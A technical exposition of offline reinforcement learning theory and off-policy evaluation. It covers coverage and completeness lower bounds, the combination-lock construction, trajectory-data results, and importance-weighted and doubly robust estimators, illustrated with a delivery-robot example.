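Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, observe that enlarging a function class can break completeness but never realizability. A class that contains only $Q^*$ is complete, since $\mathcal{T}Q^* = Q^*$. Adding one function whose Bellman update lies outside the enlarged class makes it incomplete. An engineer who switches to a bigger neural network may therefore lose a guarantee that depends on completeness.

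For a complete class and data that cover all policies, Chen and Jiang proved that fitted Q-iteration comes within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the largest possible value, with probability at least $1-\delta$, given a number of samples of order

$$n = O\left(\frac{C_{\text{all}}\,\ln(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4}\right).$$

The logarithm of the class size replaces the number of states, and the coverage coefficient remains.

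They also proved that no function class can make it unnecessary. In their construction, every sequence of actions leads to a different end point. Each end point gives a reward of 1 half the time, except one that gives it slightly more often. With three actions and ten steps, there are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ end points. A class with one candidate Q-function for each possible location of the better end point is realizable, and a second, larger class contains all the necessary updates. The logarithm of the first class's size is only about 11, and the second's is at most about 22. But neither class identifies the better end point, so a learner still has to sample the end points to find it, even if it can choose the data distribution.

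Linear formulas come with a coverage condition of their own. Let $\phi(s,a)$ be a list of $d$ numbers, called features, that describes a state-action pair. Feature coverage requires

$$\lambda_{\min}\left(\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mu}\left[\phi(s,a)\,\phi(s,a)^{\top}\right]\right) > 0,$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of the data and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue. The data then vary in every direction of the feature space. This is the condition for asking whether the log can determine all $d$ coefficients of a linear formula, and, as Che explains, in ordinary regression it suffices if the formula is correct.

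Suppose an engineer describes the robot's actions by a constant 1 and a number that is 1 for "fast" and 0 otherwise. The baseline's data give

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose smallest eigenvalue is about 0.09, so feature coverage holds. But "override" now has the same features as "normal", and the formula assigns it the same value. That is correct in the city where the emergency stop makes no difference and badly wrong in the other one. The log fits the formula equally well in both.

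Feature coverage is thus weaker than covering all policies. *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) cites a two-state example by Amortila and co-authors in which feature coverage leaves the best policy undetermined even with infinite data. Feature coverage is sufficient under a much stronger assumption, the linear Markov decision process, in which the transition probabilities and expected rewards are linear in the features. Jin and colleagues proved that with $K$ trajectories the shortfall is then of order $d^{3/2}H^2/\sqrt{K}$, up to logarithmic factors, and obtained the same rate when the data cover only the features along the best policy's trajectories.

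Chen and Jiang conjectured that realizability is not enough even with good coverage, and Foster and colleagues proved it. The problems in their proof have two actions, a coverage coefficient of at most 16 for all policies, and a class of only two functions that contains the Q-function of every policy. Any method still needs a number of samples that grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states. These problems are hard because the data include states that no policy can reach, which create misleading correlations. Foster and colleagues proved a similar result for data made up of single transitions from states that policies do visit.

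Whole trajectories can help. Che's tutorial gathers the known results for linear formulas and related settings, and the table lists some of them. "Enough" means that the amount of data required grows at most polynomially with quantities such as the horizon and the number of features.

| Assumption about the functions | Coverage | Form of the data | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realizable and Bellman complete | None | Any | No |
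| Realizable for every policy | Features only | Any | No |
| Realizable for every policy | All policies | Single transitions | No |
| Realizable for every policy | All policies | Whole trajectories | Yes |
| Bellman complete | All policies | Any | Yes |
| Linear Markov decision process | One policy | Whole trajectories | Yes |
| Realizable for one policy | One policy | Whole trajectories | No |

A "no" means that the assumptions allow at least one problem that no method can solve, so a particular log may still be good enough. Che also lists a 2024 result by Golowich and Moitra showing that covering one policy is enough under linear Bellman completeness if the rewards are linear and not random. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) does not assume completeness, but it needs a second function class that contains the ratio between the target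 policy's occupancy and the data distribution.

### Positivity and hidden confounding

In causal inference, which estimates the effects of treatments from data, positivity requires that at every recorded history the target policy can reach, each treatment it might choose had a probability above zero. If the state is the recorded history, positivity is the same as action support, and the behavior policy's probability $\pi_b(a \mid s)$ is called the propensity. Rawat adds that overlap in practice also requires these probabilities not to be too small, which corresponds to good coverage.

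Even when positivity holds, learning the effects of the actions from the logged outcomes requires sequential exchangeability, the assumption that the recorded history accounts for everything that influenced both an action and the later outcomes. The robot's log satisfies this assumption by design, because the software picks "fast" at random with the same probability everywhere.

Suppose instead that a remote operator chose the speed and picked "fast" only on empty streets, where it is harmless, and that the log doesn't record how crowded each street was. In the log, "fast" appears in about a tenth of the choices with no visible pattern, and no accident ever follows it. Policy B seems to have action support and a perfect record, but once deployed, it would also choose "fast" on crowded streets. Logging more "fast" choices by the same operator would not reveal the danger. Rawat likewise warns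 that exploration can improve coverage without removing confounding.

If the company did record how crowded the streets were, crowding would no longer be a hidden confounder, but the log would lack support for "fast" on crowded streets, where it was never chosen. Adding variables to the state makes exchangeability more plausible but positivity harder to satisfy. An analyst therefore has to check support using the same state variables that are meant to account for the confounding.

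## How coverage shrinks over many steps

At the robot's first choice, policy B picks "fast" ten times as often as the baseline does. If the state is the full record of the trip, this factor of ten multiplies at every later choice, because B reaches each later state only by choosing "fast" every time. The baseline starts a trip with $h$ "fast" choices in a row with probability $0.1^h$, and B always does, so the ratio of B's occupancy to the baseline's at step $h$ is $10^h$. Sensor readings don't change this ratio, because they are equally likely under both policies given the same choices.

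| "Fast" choices in a row from the start | Occupancy ratio | Trips expected in a log of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 10 | 10,000,000,000 | 0.000001 |

Policy B has action support throughout, and its concentrability coefficient is finite. But the company would have to record about 10 billion trips to expect one with only "fast" choices.

### What drives the growth

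Suppose instead that the robot's speed had no effect on what it meets next, and that staff could record each near miss at the choice where it happened. The state could then be just the number of the current choice. At each of the ten choices, B would pick "fast" with probability 1 and the baseline with probability 0.1, so the ratio would be 10 at every step. The log would hold about 1,000 "fast" choices for each step, and the company could estimate B's near misses per trip by finding the average number of near misses per "fast" choice at each step and adding the ten averages. If 1 percent of "fast" choices led to a near miss, the true figure would be 0.1 per trip, and the estimate would have a standard error of about 0.01.

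Both cases have the same number of steps and the same action probabilities, but they differ in how long a choice affects the trip. If the risk depended on the current choice and the one before it, the ratio for "fast" after "fast" would be 100 from the second choice onward. The log would contain about 900 such pairs.

For policy A, the coefficient with full records is $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. The ratio is that large only when A chooses "fast" all ten times, which it does on about one in ten million trips. Because the coefficient is a maximum, it can greatly overstate how much data a policy needs.

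### The combination lock

With B, the company at least knows which sequence of choices it is asking about. A learner that has to find a good policy doesn't know which sequence matters, and Xiao and colleagues worked out what this costs. In their setting, someone fixes a logging policy before learning anything about the environment and then records whole episodes, which is another word for trajectories. From these the learner must produce a policy whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, with probability at least $1-\delta$. If there are $S$ states, $A$ actions in each state and $H$ steps, the number of episodes needed in the worst case is at least of order

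$$\frac{A^{\min(S-1,\,H)}\,\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

This holds for every logging policy and every learning algorithm, even if the environment's transitions involve no chance.

The proof uses a combination lock, which is a chain of $H$ states plus a dead end. In each state of the chain, one action leads to the next state and all the others lead to the dead end, where the episode runs out without reward. The only reward comes from taking the right action in the last state of the chain. The right action in each state is the one the logging policy picks least often. That action has probability at most $1/A$, so a logged episode takes all $H$ right actions with probability at most $1/A^H$.

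The lock comes in two versions. Opening it gives a noisy reward with standard deviation 1 and mean $+2\varepsilon$ in the first version or $-2\varepsilon$ in the second. The best policy opens the lock in the first version and leaves it shut in the second. A policy that opens it less than half the time loses more than $\varepsilon$ in the first version, and one that opens it at least half the time loses at least $\varepsilon$ in the second. The learner therefore has to learn the sign of the mean reward, and only episodes that opened the lock provide evidence about it.

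Statisticians measure how easily data can tell two hypotheses apart by their relative entropy. For $m$ episodes from the two locks, it is at most $8m\varepsilon^2/A^H$. By a standard inequality, the learner then fails in at least one version with a probability of at least

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\exp\left(-\frac{8m\varepsilon^2}{A^H}\right).$$

Keeping this below $\delta$ takes more than $A^H \ln(1/(4\delta))/(8\varepsilon^2)$ episodes.

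A lock with 4 actions and 10 steps needs at least 11 states, enough for a chain of ten and a dead end. Even a logging policy that picks all actions equally often opens this lock only about once in a million episodes, because $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the remaining factor in the bound is about 20, so the bound is about 21 million episodes. In a log of 10,000 episodes, about two would get past the sixth state. The learner could work out the first six actions of the combination, but would almost certainly have no record of the reward.

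The exponent is the smaller of $S-1$ and $H$ because each link in the chain requires both a state and a step. With only five states, the chain has four links and the factor falls to $4^4 = 256$.

Xiao and colleagues also give an upper bound for uniform logging. Their learner estimates the transition probabilities from observed frequencies and computes the best policy for the estimated environment. If there are at least as many states as steps, it needs at most on the order of $A^{H+2}/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, times a polynomial in the number of states and the horizon. The argument is that uniform logging gives every action probability $1/A$, so no policy can visit a state-action pair at step $h$ more than $A^h$ times as often as the logging policy does.

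The bound stated for problems with fewer states than steps has $S$ in the exponent, but its proof has a gap. The proof treats the uniform policy as if it drew one fixed policy at random before each episode and followed it to the end. The two differ when an episode returns to a state, because a fixed policy would repeat its earlier action there. Suppose one of $A$ actions keeps a robot where it is and the others end the trip. A policy that always stays is $A^{10}$ times as likely as the uniform policy to take that action at the tenth step, although the problem has only two states. The lower bound doesn't depend on this argument.

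### Other logging policies and better starting points

Uniform logging gives the smallest worst-case factor. Under any other logging policy, the factor $A$ for each link becomes one divided by the probability of the least likely action in that state. If the robot had only "normal" and "fast", the factor for ten links would be $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ under uniform logging and $10^{10}$ under the baseline, which picks "fast" a tenth of the time. With "override" included, the baseline's factor is infinite because it never picks that action.

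This does not justify logging uniformly in practice. The lock is designed so that the right actions are the ones the logging policy rarely takes. An engineer with reason to think that good policies resemble the baseline would do better to collect data near it. A uniform policy would also switch off the emergency stop at a third of all choices, which would be unacceptable.

A good starting policy doesn't help in the worst case either. Xiao and colleagues studied environments where the logging policy is already within $2\varepsilon$ of the best and the goal is to find a policy within $\varepsilon$. The exponential bound still holds. In the lock example, a policy that hardly ever opens the lock earns almost nothing, yet it is within $2\varepsilon$ of the best because the reward behind the lock is only $2\varepsilon$. All the remaining improvement is in the part of the environment that the log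 doesn't reach. A company therefore can't be sure of avoiding the problem by first training a decent policy and then logging its behavior once. The result is about guaranteeing that the gap is halved, and smaller improvements may still be possible in states that the logging policy visits often.

For never-ending tasks judged by long-run average reward, no finite number of episodes is always enough. For example, the last state of a chain might lead to a permanent reward with a small probability $p$ and otherwise back to the start. A policy that always takes the right action eventually reaches the reward, so $p$ doesn't affect its long-run average. But a smaller $p$ makes the reward rarer in the log, and $p$ can be arbitrarily small.

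### If the engineer could sample any state and action

The cost falls sharply if an engineer can put the system into any state and order any action. The example lock has 11 states and 4 actions, which makes 44 state-action pairs. Trying each pair 68 times, or about 3,000 samples in all, reveals the whole combination and gives the sign of the reward with 95 percent confidence. In general, Xiao and colleagues note that the number of samples needed for a discounted problem is of order

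$$\frac{SA}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3},$$

apart from logarithmic factors, and they prove a matching lower bound. The number of states and actions enters as a product, with no exponent that grows with the horizon.

A learner that can change its policy while collecting data can also open the lock with little data. It tries the actions in the first state until one leads to the next state, keeps that action, and repeats this in each later state, which takes at most 40 episodes in total. Learning from whole episodes therefore takes a large number of them only when the policy cannot be revised after the early ones.

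### When whole trajectories help

The lock is hard even though its log consists of whole trajectories. Trajectories can help when coverage is good but there are so many states that each appears in the log only once, as with camera images.

Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, construct a problem that shows what a learner can miss when its data consists of isolated transitions. We can picture it as a robot choosing between two roads. On each road, the robot sees one of a great many camera images, and the road then ends at one of two bridges. At the good bridge, the logged action earns 1. At the bad bridge, the logged action earns 0. Two other actions are available there but never appear in the log; one earns 1 and the other loses 2. The robot should therefore take the road to the good bridge.

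In a log of isolated transitions, some records link a road to an image and others link an image to a bridge. The learner can connect a road with its bridge only if the same image appears in both kinds of record. With $S$ images, this takes on the order of $\sqrt{S}$ records, or about 1,000 for a million images. Giving the learner a class of Q-functions doesn't help. An all-knowing robot could earn 1 after any image, so every function in the class gives all images the same value. A single whole trajectory records both the road and its bridge, so the learner doesn't need a repeated image to connect them.

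The only other clue to which road is better is its initial reward, which is higher by $\Delta$ on average. Detecting this difference takes about $1/\Delta^2$ samples. A learner that cannot distinguish two actions whose values differ by $\Delta$ normally loses only $\Delta$ by guessing, but here a random guess loses about one half, because the robot has not learned what to do at the bad bridge.

Liu, Snyder and Wei then extended the construction so that whole trajectories are not enough either. The number needed is at least of order

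$$\min\left(2^H,\; \sqrt{S},\; 1/\Delta^2\right),$$

apart from a factor of $1/\varepsilon$ and a polynomial in $H$. This is so even though the log covers the best policy well and the function class is both realizable and Bellman complete. Completeness is sufficient if the data cover all policies, but in general it is not if they cover only the best one.

Foster and colleagues show that without completeness, even coverage of all policies isn't enough when the data consist of single transitions and omit the later steps of each trajectory. Their results left open whether complete trajectories would be enough.

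Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári (2024), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL*, proved that logged trajectories are enough to find a near-optimal policy if the data cover all policies and every policy's value is a linear function of $d$ known features. Without states where the choice of action hardly matters, the problem would be a linear Markov decision process, which is much easier to learn. The method therefore skips these states by following the logged actions through them, adding up the rewards on the way, and continuing from the next state where the choice matters. This requires knowing what followed each skipped state, which isolated transitions don't show.

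Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan (2025), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL*, extended the result to estimating a given policy's value, provided that the behavior policy is known, as it is for the robot. They also reduced the number of trajectories needed to find a good policy to the order of

$$\frac{C_{\text{all}}^3\, H^7\, d^3}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

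With ten steps, ten features and a coverage coefficient of 10, the numerator alone is $10^{13}$. The formula is polynomial, but it gives no guarantee for a log of ordinary size. The coefficient for all policies can also grow exponentially with the number of steps, as in the combination lock, where it is at least $A^H$ under any logging policy.

The assumption that the function class contains every policy's value function also matters. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Role of State Aggregation and Trajectory Data*, Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024) proved that if the class contains only the target policy's Q-function, estimating that policy's value can take a number of trajectories exponential in the horizon $H$. This can happen even with two actions, a class of two functions, and a concentrability coefficient of only order $H^3$.

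At each step in the example, the system is in one of three conditions. The target policy moves it from the first condition to the second, then to the third, where it stays. The log covers the third condition well, so the target policy is well covered. But the function class assigns equal values to the first two conditions, and a learner that never sees the same state twice cannot distinguish them. The first is much more common in the log than the second, so the target policy's action usually appears to keep the system in this merged group. The learner therefore cannot rule out that the target policy stays in the group until the end, and the log's data on the group shrink by about half with every step.

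Following a trajectory for a few steps would expose the mistake. To prevent this, Jia and colleagues add steps at which one action leaves the condition unchanged and the other redraws it at random from its usual distribution in the log. The behavior policy picks each action with probability one half. With 19 such steps, only about one trajectory in 500,000 has no redraw, so whole trajectories contain practically no more information than separate transitions.

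### Exponential costs with linear formulas

With linear formulas, errors can also grow from step to step, so a long horizon can require far more data. Che presents a 2021 theorem by Wang and co-authors showing that a learner can need on the order of $(d/2)^H$ samples for $d$ features and $H$ steps, even if the data vary in every direction of the feature space and the value of every policy is linear in the features. For 20 features and 10 steps, that is $10^{10}$ samples. Each round of regression relies on the previous round's estimates for the next states, and if the data are thin there, the error can grow by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$ per step. In the same example, this multiplies the error by about 3 million over the ten steps.

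Wang's hard problems have few states, so sampling all state-action pairs equally would solve them. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, 2020) therefore studies a learner with much better data. An adviser who knows the whole class of possible problems chooses the best data in advance, and the learner sees the exact reward and transition probabilities for every pair in the data. For tasks without a fixed end, the number of pairs needed can still grow exponentially with the number of features.

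Noise plays no part in this. The learner never observes a value directly, only how the value of one pair relates to the value of the next, and this relation can be uninformative. Suppose there is a single feature $\phi$, the value of a pair is $\theta\phi$, and $\gamma = 0.99$. A pair with feature 0.99 earns nothing and leads to a pair with feature 1. The equation for its value is

$$0.99\,\theta = 0 + 0.99 \times 1 \times \theta,$$

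which is true for every $\theta$. With one feature, sampling a pair with feature 1 would help. With many features, the informative pairs can all lie in a narrow cone around an unknown direction, and data chosen in advance would have to cover every such cone. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and 21 features, Zanette's bound for estimating a policy's value exceeds $10^{13}$ pairs.

In the related problem of finding the best policy, a learner that collects its own data needs only $d+1$ policies, because it can use the first transitions it sees to decide where to look. The difficulty also disappears when the number of steps is fixed. Working backward from the last step, a learner with exact feedback can identify the values from $dH$ well-chosen pairs, or 100 for ten features and the robot's ten choices. The robot's log has noisy outcomes, and nobody chose its pairs for this purpose, so growing errors are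 the more relevant danger.

### How far the worst case applies in practice

The combination lock is an extreme case because it has only one way to succeed, every mistake is final, and no reward along the way shows whether the robot is on the right path. If two of the four actions were right in each state, uniform logging would open the lock on average once in 1,024 episodes instead of about once in a million. With two treatments and three decision points, the factor is only $2^3 = 8$. Driving a delivery robot is also easier than opening the lock, since many sequences of "normal" and "fast" end without an accident.

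Results on standard test problems are better than the bounds might suggest. Xiao and colleagues mention a 2021 study by Brandfonbrener and co-authors in which a single round of cautious improvement on the behavior policy did surprisingly well. Brandfonbrener's group suspected that favorable structure in the environments and behavior policies was part of the reason. A new application may lack this structure, so the good results are weak evidence about it.

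A log can also fail to show whether the structure exists. Suppose the robot's brakes overheat after five "fast" choices in a row. Policy B would overheat them on every trip, but the expected number of such runs in the 10,000 logged trips is only 0.6. A model in which only the last two choices affect the risk would fit the log well and wrongly predict that B is safe.

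## Estimating another policy's value and checking the log

Before any of its three candidate policies drives, the delivery company wants to estimate how safe each would be. Estimating one policy's value from another policy's actions is called off-policy evaluation. Some methods reweight the logged trips, others fit a function that predicts rewards, and some combine the two. Most return a number even where the log contains no evidence, so the company also has to check whether its log can support the estimate.

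### Weighting whole trips

Let $R(\tau)$ be the total reward of a trajectory $\tau$. The value of a target policy is the average of $R(\tau)$ over the trajectories it would produce, and we can split them by whether the behavior policy could have produced them too:

$$V^\pi = \sum_{\tau:\,p_{\pi_b}(\tau)>0} p_\pi(\tau)R(\tau) \;+ \sum_{\tau:\,p_{\pi_b}(\tau)=0} p_\pi(\tau)R(\tau).$$

The log says nothing about the second sum. If the target policy has action support, that sum is zero, and this is the only line of the derivation that uses support. In the first sum we can multiply and divide by $p_{\pi_b}(\tau)$, which leaves

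$$V^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\left[\frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_{\pi_b}(\tau)}\,R(\tau)\right].$$

The two policies face the same starting states and transitions, so those factors cancel. What remains is the importance weight, a product of known action probabilities:

$$w(\tau) = \prod_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_b(a_h\mid s_h)}.$$

The estimate is the average of $w_iR_i$ over the $n$ logged trips. It requires no model of streets or pedestrians. If support holds and the probabilities are correct, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all the logs the behavior policy could have produced equals the other policy's true value.

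For policy A, each "normal" choice multiplies the weight by $0.8/0.9 \approx 0.89$, and each "fast" choice multiplies it by $0.2/0.1 = 2$. A trip with no "fast" choices has a weight of 0.31, and a trip with five has a weight of 17.8. One accident on a trip with five "fast" choices therefore lowers the estimate as much as 58 accidents on trips with none.

For policy B, a trip has a weight of zero unless all ten choices were "fast", in which case the weight is $10^{10}$. The company can expect 0.000001 such trips in its log, so the estimate will almost certainly be 0, even if B never has an accident. The method is still unbiased, because about one log in a million would contain a matching trip and, if that trip ended well, give an estimate of 1,000,000.

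### What the weights leave out

Without support, the second sum is missing from the estimate. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, worked out the error for problems with a single decision. Let $\mathcal{U}(s)$ be the actions that the behavior policy never takes in state $s$, and $r(s,a)$ the average reward. Then

$$\text{bias} = -\,\mathbb{E}_s\left[\sum_{a\in\mathcal{U}(s)}\pi(a\mid s)\,r(s,a)\right].$$

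For whole trips, the weighted estimate omits the reward that the target policy would collect on trips with at least one unsupported action, so its bias is minus that reward. About 40 percent of policy C's trips contain an "override", and the weighted estimate is 0.60 in both cities. The true value is 1 in the city where the emergency stop makes no difference, because those trips would all end well, and 0.60 in the city where every "override" leads to an accident.

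Plain weighting thus in effect gives every unsupported trip a reward of 0. This is cautious only if 0 is the worst possible reward. If the staff had entered 0 for a trip without an accident and −1 for a trip with one, policy C would get an estimate of 0, the best possible score, in both cities.

Sachdeva and colleagues also found a way to measure the gap from the weights themselves. They call the probability that the target policy puts on actions the behavior policy never takes the support divergence, $D(\pi\mid\pi_b)$, and proved that

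$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\right] + D(\pi\mid\pi_b) = 1.$$

An action with behavior probability $\pi_b$ and weight $\pi/\pi_b$ adds exactly $\pi$ to the expected weight, and an action the behavior policy never takes adds nothing. So at the first choice, policy C has an expected weight of 0.95 and a support divergence of 0.05. Over whole trips, its expected weight is $0.95^{10}\approx 0.60$, and the remaining 0.40 is the share of policy C's trips with at least one "override".

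The identity holds in expectation, so the mean weight in a finite log only estimates the expected weight. The sampling guarantee of Sachdeva and colleagues relies on the fact that the mean weight is off by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $2\exp(-2n\varepsilon^2p_{\min}^2)$, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest positive probability under the behavior policy. For a single choice by the robot, $p_{\min}=0.1$, so with 10,000 trips the error is below about 0.14 with 95 percent confidence. For whole trips, $p_{\min}$ is $10^{-10}$, and the bound is too loose to be useful. In practice the standard error of the weights is more informative. For policy C's whole trips it is about 0.0003, so chance can't explain a mean of 0.60 rather than 1.

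### Reducing the noise in the weights

An action at the eighth choice cannot affect a reward received at the third. Per-decision importance sampling therefore weights each reward only by the choices made up to that point:

$$\hat V_{\text{PD}} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{h=1}^H w_{i,1:h}\,r_{i,h},$$

where $w_{i,1:h}$ is the product of the first $h$ ratios. Dropping the later ratios leaves the expectation unchanged because each of them averages 1, given the trip so far. That again requires support, since for policy C they average 0.95. If staff recorded near misses at every choice, this would help a good deal. Under policy A the variance of the weight is 0.11 after one choice and 1.87 after ten. It does nothing for the actual log, whose only reward comes at the end.

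Self-normalized importance sampling, also called weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of trips:

$$\hat V_{\text{SN}} = \frac{\sum_i w_iR_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Suppose none of the 10,000 trips had an accident. The plain estimate for policy A is then the mean weight, which might be 1.02, even though a probability can't exceed 1. The self-normalized estimate is exactly 1. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) reports that the self-normalized estimator has some bias, which disappears as the log grows, and that it is usually more accurate in practice than the plain one.

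But the division also hides missing support. For policy C, the self-normalized estimate approaches the value of the trips where C does not override. On the log without accidents, it is 1, while plain weighting gives 0.60. For policy B, the estimate is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero. If the log contained one matching trip, the estimate would equal that trip's outcome, whatever the true accident rate.

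### Adding a prediction

A doubly robust estimator starts from a predicted value and uses the weights only to correct it. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea from single decisions to sequences. With an estimated Q-function $\hat Q$ and $\hat V(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\hat Q(s,a)$, the estimate for a task with a fixed end is

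$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left[\hat V(s_{i,1}) + \sum_{h=1}^H w_{i,1:h}\left(r_{i,h}+\hat V(s_{i,h+1})-\hat Q(s_{i,h},a_{i,h})\right)\right],$$

where $\hat V$ is zero after the last step. The expression in the inner brackets is the gap between what followed an action and what $\hat Q$ predicted.

If the behavior probabilities are right and the target policy has support, the corrections remove the error in $\hat Q$ on average, however large that error is. If $\hat Q$ is right, the corrections average to zero even when the weights are wrong. A good $\hat Q$ also reduces the noise, because large weights then multiply small gaps. Some noise remains if the environment is random. Voloshin and colleagues found that randomness in transitions and rewards hurts doubly robust methods more than methods without weights.

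Neither protection extends to unsupported actions. Sachdeva and colleagues showed that a doubly robust estimator uses the predicted reward for them. Tamano (2025) notes in *DOLCE* that the bias then depends on the reward model's error on those actions. In the log without accidents, a $\hat Q$ that equals 1 everywhere fits perfectly. Every correction is therefore zero, and the estimate for policy C is 1 with no visible uncertainty, even though it is wrong by 0.4 in the second city.

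### Doing without products of weights

Fitted Q evaluation uses no behavior probabilities at all. It is the same procedure as fitted Q-iteration, except that the target for each regression averages over the target policy's next action instead of taking the maximum:

$$r+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,\hat Q_{N-1}(s',a').$$

After the last round, the analyst averages $\hat Q$ over the starting states and the target policy's first actions. Voloshin and colleagues found that this worked best among the methods without weights when data were limited. It relies on good coverage and on a function class that can represent the correct answer in every round. Where the log is thin, the regression fills in values from other states and actions, and the next round is fitted using those values. A model-based estimator learns the transition probabilities and simulates the target policy. Its errors also accumulate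 over a long trip, and it was among the worst methods in Voloshin and colleagues' complex tasks.

Occupancy-ratio estimators keep the weights but attach them to state-action pairs instead of sequences. If $\omega_h(s,a)$ is the target policy's occupancy at step $h$ divided by the behavior policy's, then $V^\pi=\sum_h\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[\omega_h(s_h,a_h)\,r_h]$. For a task with a fixed end, an analyst can compute the ratio forward through the trip:

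$$\omega_{h+1}(s',a') = \frac{\pi(a'\mid s')}{\pi_b(a'\mid s')}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\left[\omega_h(s_h,a_h)\mid s_{h+1}=s'\right].$$

The average on the right pools all the routes by which logged trips reached the same state, which keeps the weights from multiplying. If the robot's state is the full record of the trip, only one route leads to each state, so averaging changes nothing. The method helps with policy B only in cases like the near-miss example, where the state can be just the number of the current choice and the ratio stays at 10. If earlier choices do affect the risk, the estimate is wrong because that state omits them.

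With images or other rich states, the ratio has to be estimated with a fitted function, which adds another assumption. Voloshin and colleagues found their version highly competitive on long tasks with few states, but it could do worse than other methods on images, where it was hard to choose a good measure of similarity between states. The 2026 paper *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* tries to relax the assumptions about the function class.

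### Effective sample size

A log of 10,000 trips gives a much less precise estimate if a few trips carry most of the weight. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, which Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, compute as

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size equals $n$ if all weights are the same and 1 if a single trip has all the weight. For policy A, the average squared ratio at one choice is $0.9\times0.889^2+0.1\times2^2=1.11$. Over ten choices, the average squared weight is 2.87. Since the mean weight is 1, the effective sample size is about $10{,}000/2.87\approx3{,}490$. The formula is almost certainly undefined for policy B, because the log almost certainly has no trip with a weight above zero.

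A high effective sample size does not show that support holds. Policy C has an effective sample size of about 9,970, nearly the whole log, because its weights are close to equal. They range only from 0.56 for a trip of ten "normal" choices to 1 for a trip of ten "fast" ones. Multiplying every weight by 0.6 doesn't change the effective sample size, so this measure can't be used to detect that 40 percent of the target policy's trips are missing.

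### An ordered check

The order of the checks matters because policy C has a high effective sample size and no dominant trips, so an analyst who looked only at those two figures would trust its estimate.

1. Start with the recorded probabilities. The behavior policy must give a positive probability to every action that the target policy might take. The robot's software settings rule out policy C at this point.
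2. Compute the mean weight, both for whole trips and after each choice, and compare it with 1. For policy A, the standard error is 0.014, so most logs will give a mean between 0.97 and 1.03. A mean well below 1 suggests missing support, or trips with very large weights that are too rare to appear in the log, as with policy B. A mean that is clearly above 1 suggests wrong probabilities, because missing support can only lower the expected weight.
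3. Compute the effective sample size and judge it against the precision the decision needs.
4. Find the share of the total weight that belongs to the heaviest trips. If a few trips dominate, recompute the estimate without each of them, and look up what happened on them.
5. Count the logged examples of each action in each kind of state, and compare them with how often the target policy would take that action there. This can uncover gaps that the averages hide. If a policy otherwise like A picked "override" with probability 0.005 at the tenth choice only, the mean weight would fall by 0.005, which is less than half its standard error.

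| Check | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions have a recorded probability above zero | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mean weight | 0.97 to 1.03 | Almost certainly 0 | 0.60 |
| Effective sample size | About 3,490 | None | About 9,970 |
| Share of weight on the heaviest 100 trips | About 10 percent | None | About 1 percent |
| Logged examples of the critical behavior | About 10,000 "fast" choices | 0.000001 expected trips with ten "fast" | No "override" |

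Policy A passes the check, though its estimate is noisier than one would expect from the size of the log. Evaluating policy B from the log requires a further assumption about how long a choice affects the trip, and policy C cannot be evaluated at all without an assumption about "override".

### Estimated probabilities and hidden causes

Clinicians don't record the probability with which they chose a treatment, so an analyst has to estimate it from the same kind of data, and small errors in the estimate multiply across successive choices. Suppose the company had no software settings and estimated the probability of "fast" at 0.08 instead of 0.10. Policy A's weights would average 1.03 at each choice and 1.38 over ten choices. The second check would catch this error but miss errors that cancel in the average.

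Voloshin and colleagues found that poor estimates of the behavior policy can make weighted and doubly robust methods less accurate than simple regression. But they also mention earlier work in which estimated probabilities sometimes gave better results than the true ones.

Smoothing the estimates can hide missing support. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) trains a model to imitate the clinicians and mixes in a uniform distribution with weight 0.05. If the company did this with three actions, the baseline would appear to choose "override" with probability 0.017. Policy C would then pass the first check, and its mean weight would rise from 0.60 to 0.72, although the log would still contain no "override".

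Analysts also often soften the target policy, because if it always takes the recommended action, every trajectory that departs from it even once gets zero weight. Sun and Tang, for example, evaluate a policy that follows the recommendation 90 percent of the time and otherwise imitates the clinicians. This raises the effective sample size, but the estimate then describes the softened policy, which might follow every recommendation on only about a quarter of trajectories with 13 decisions.

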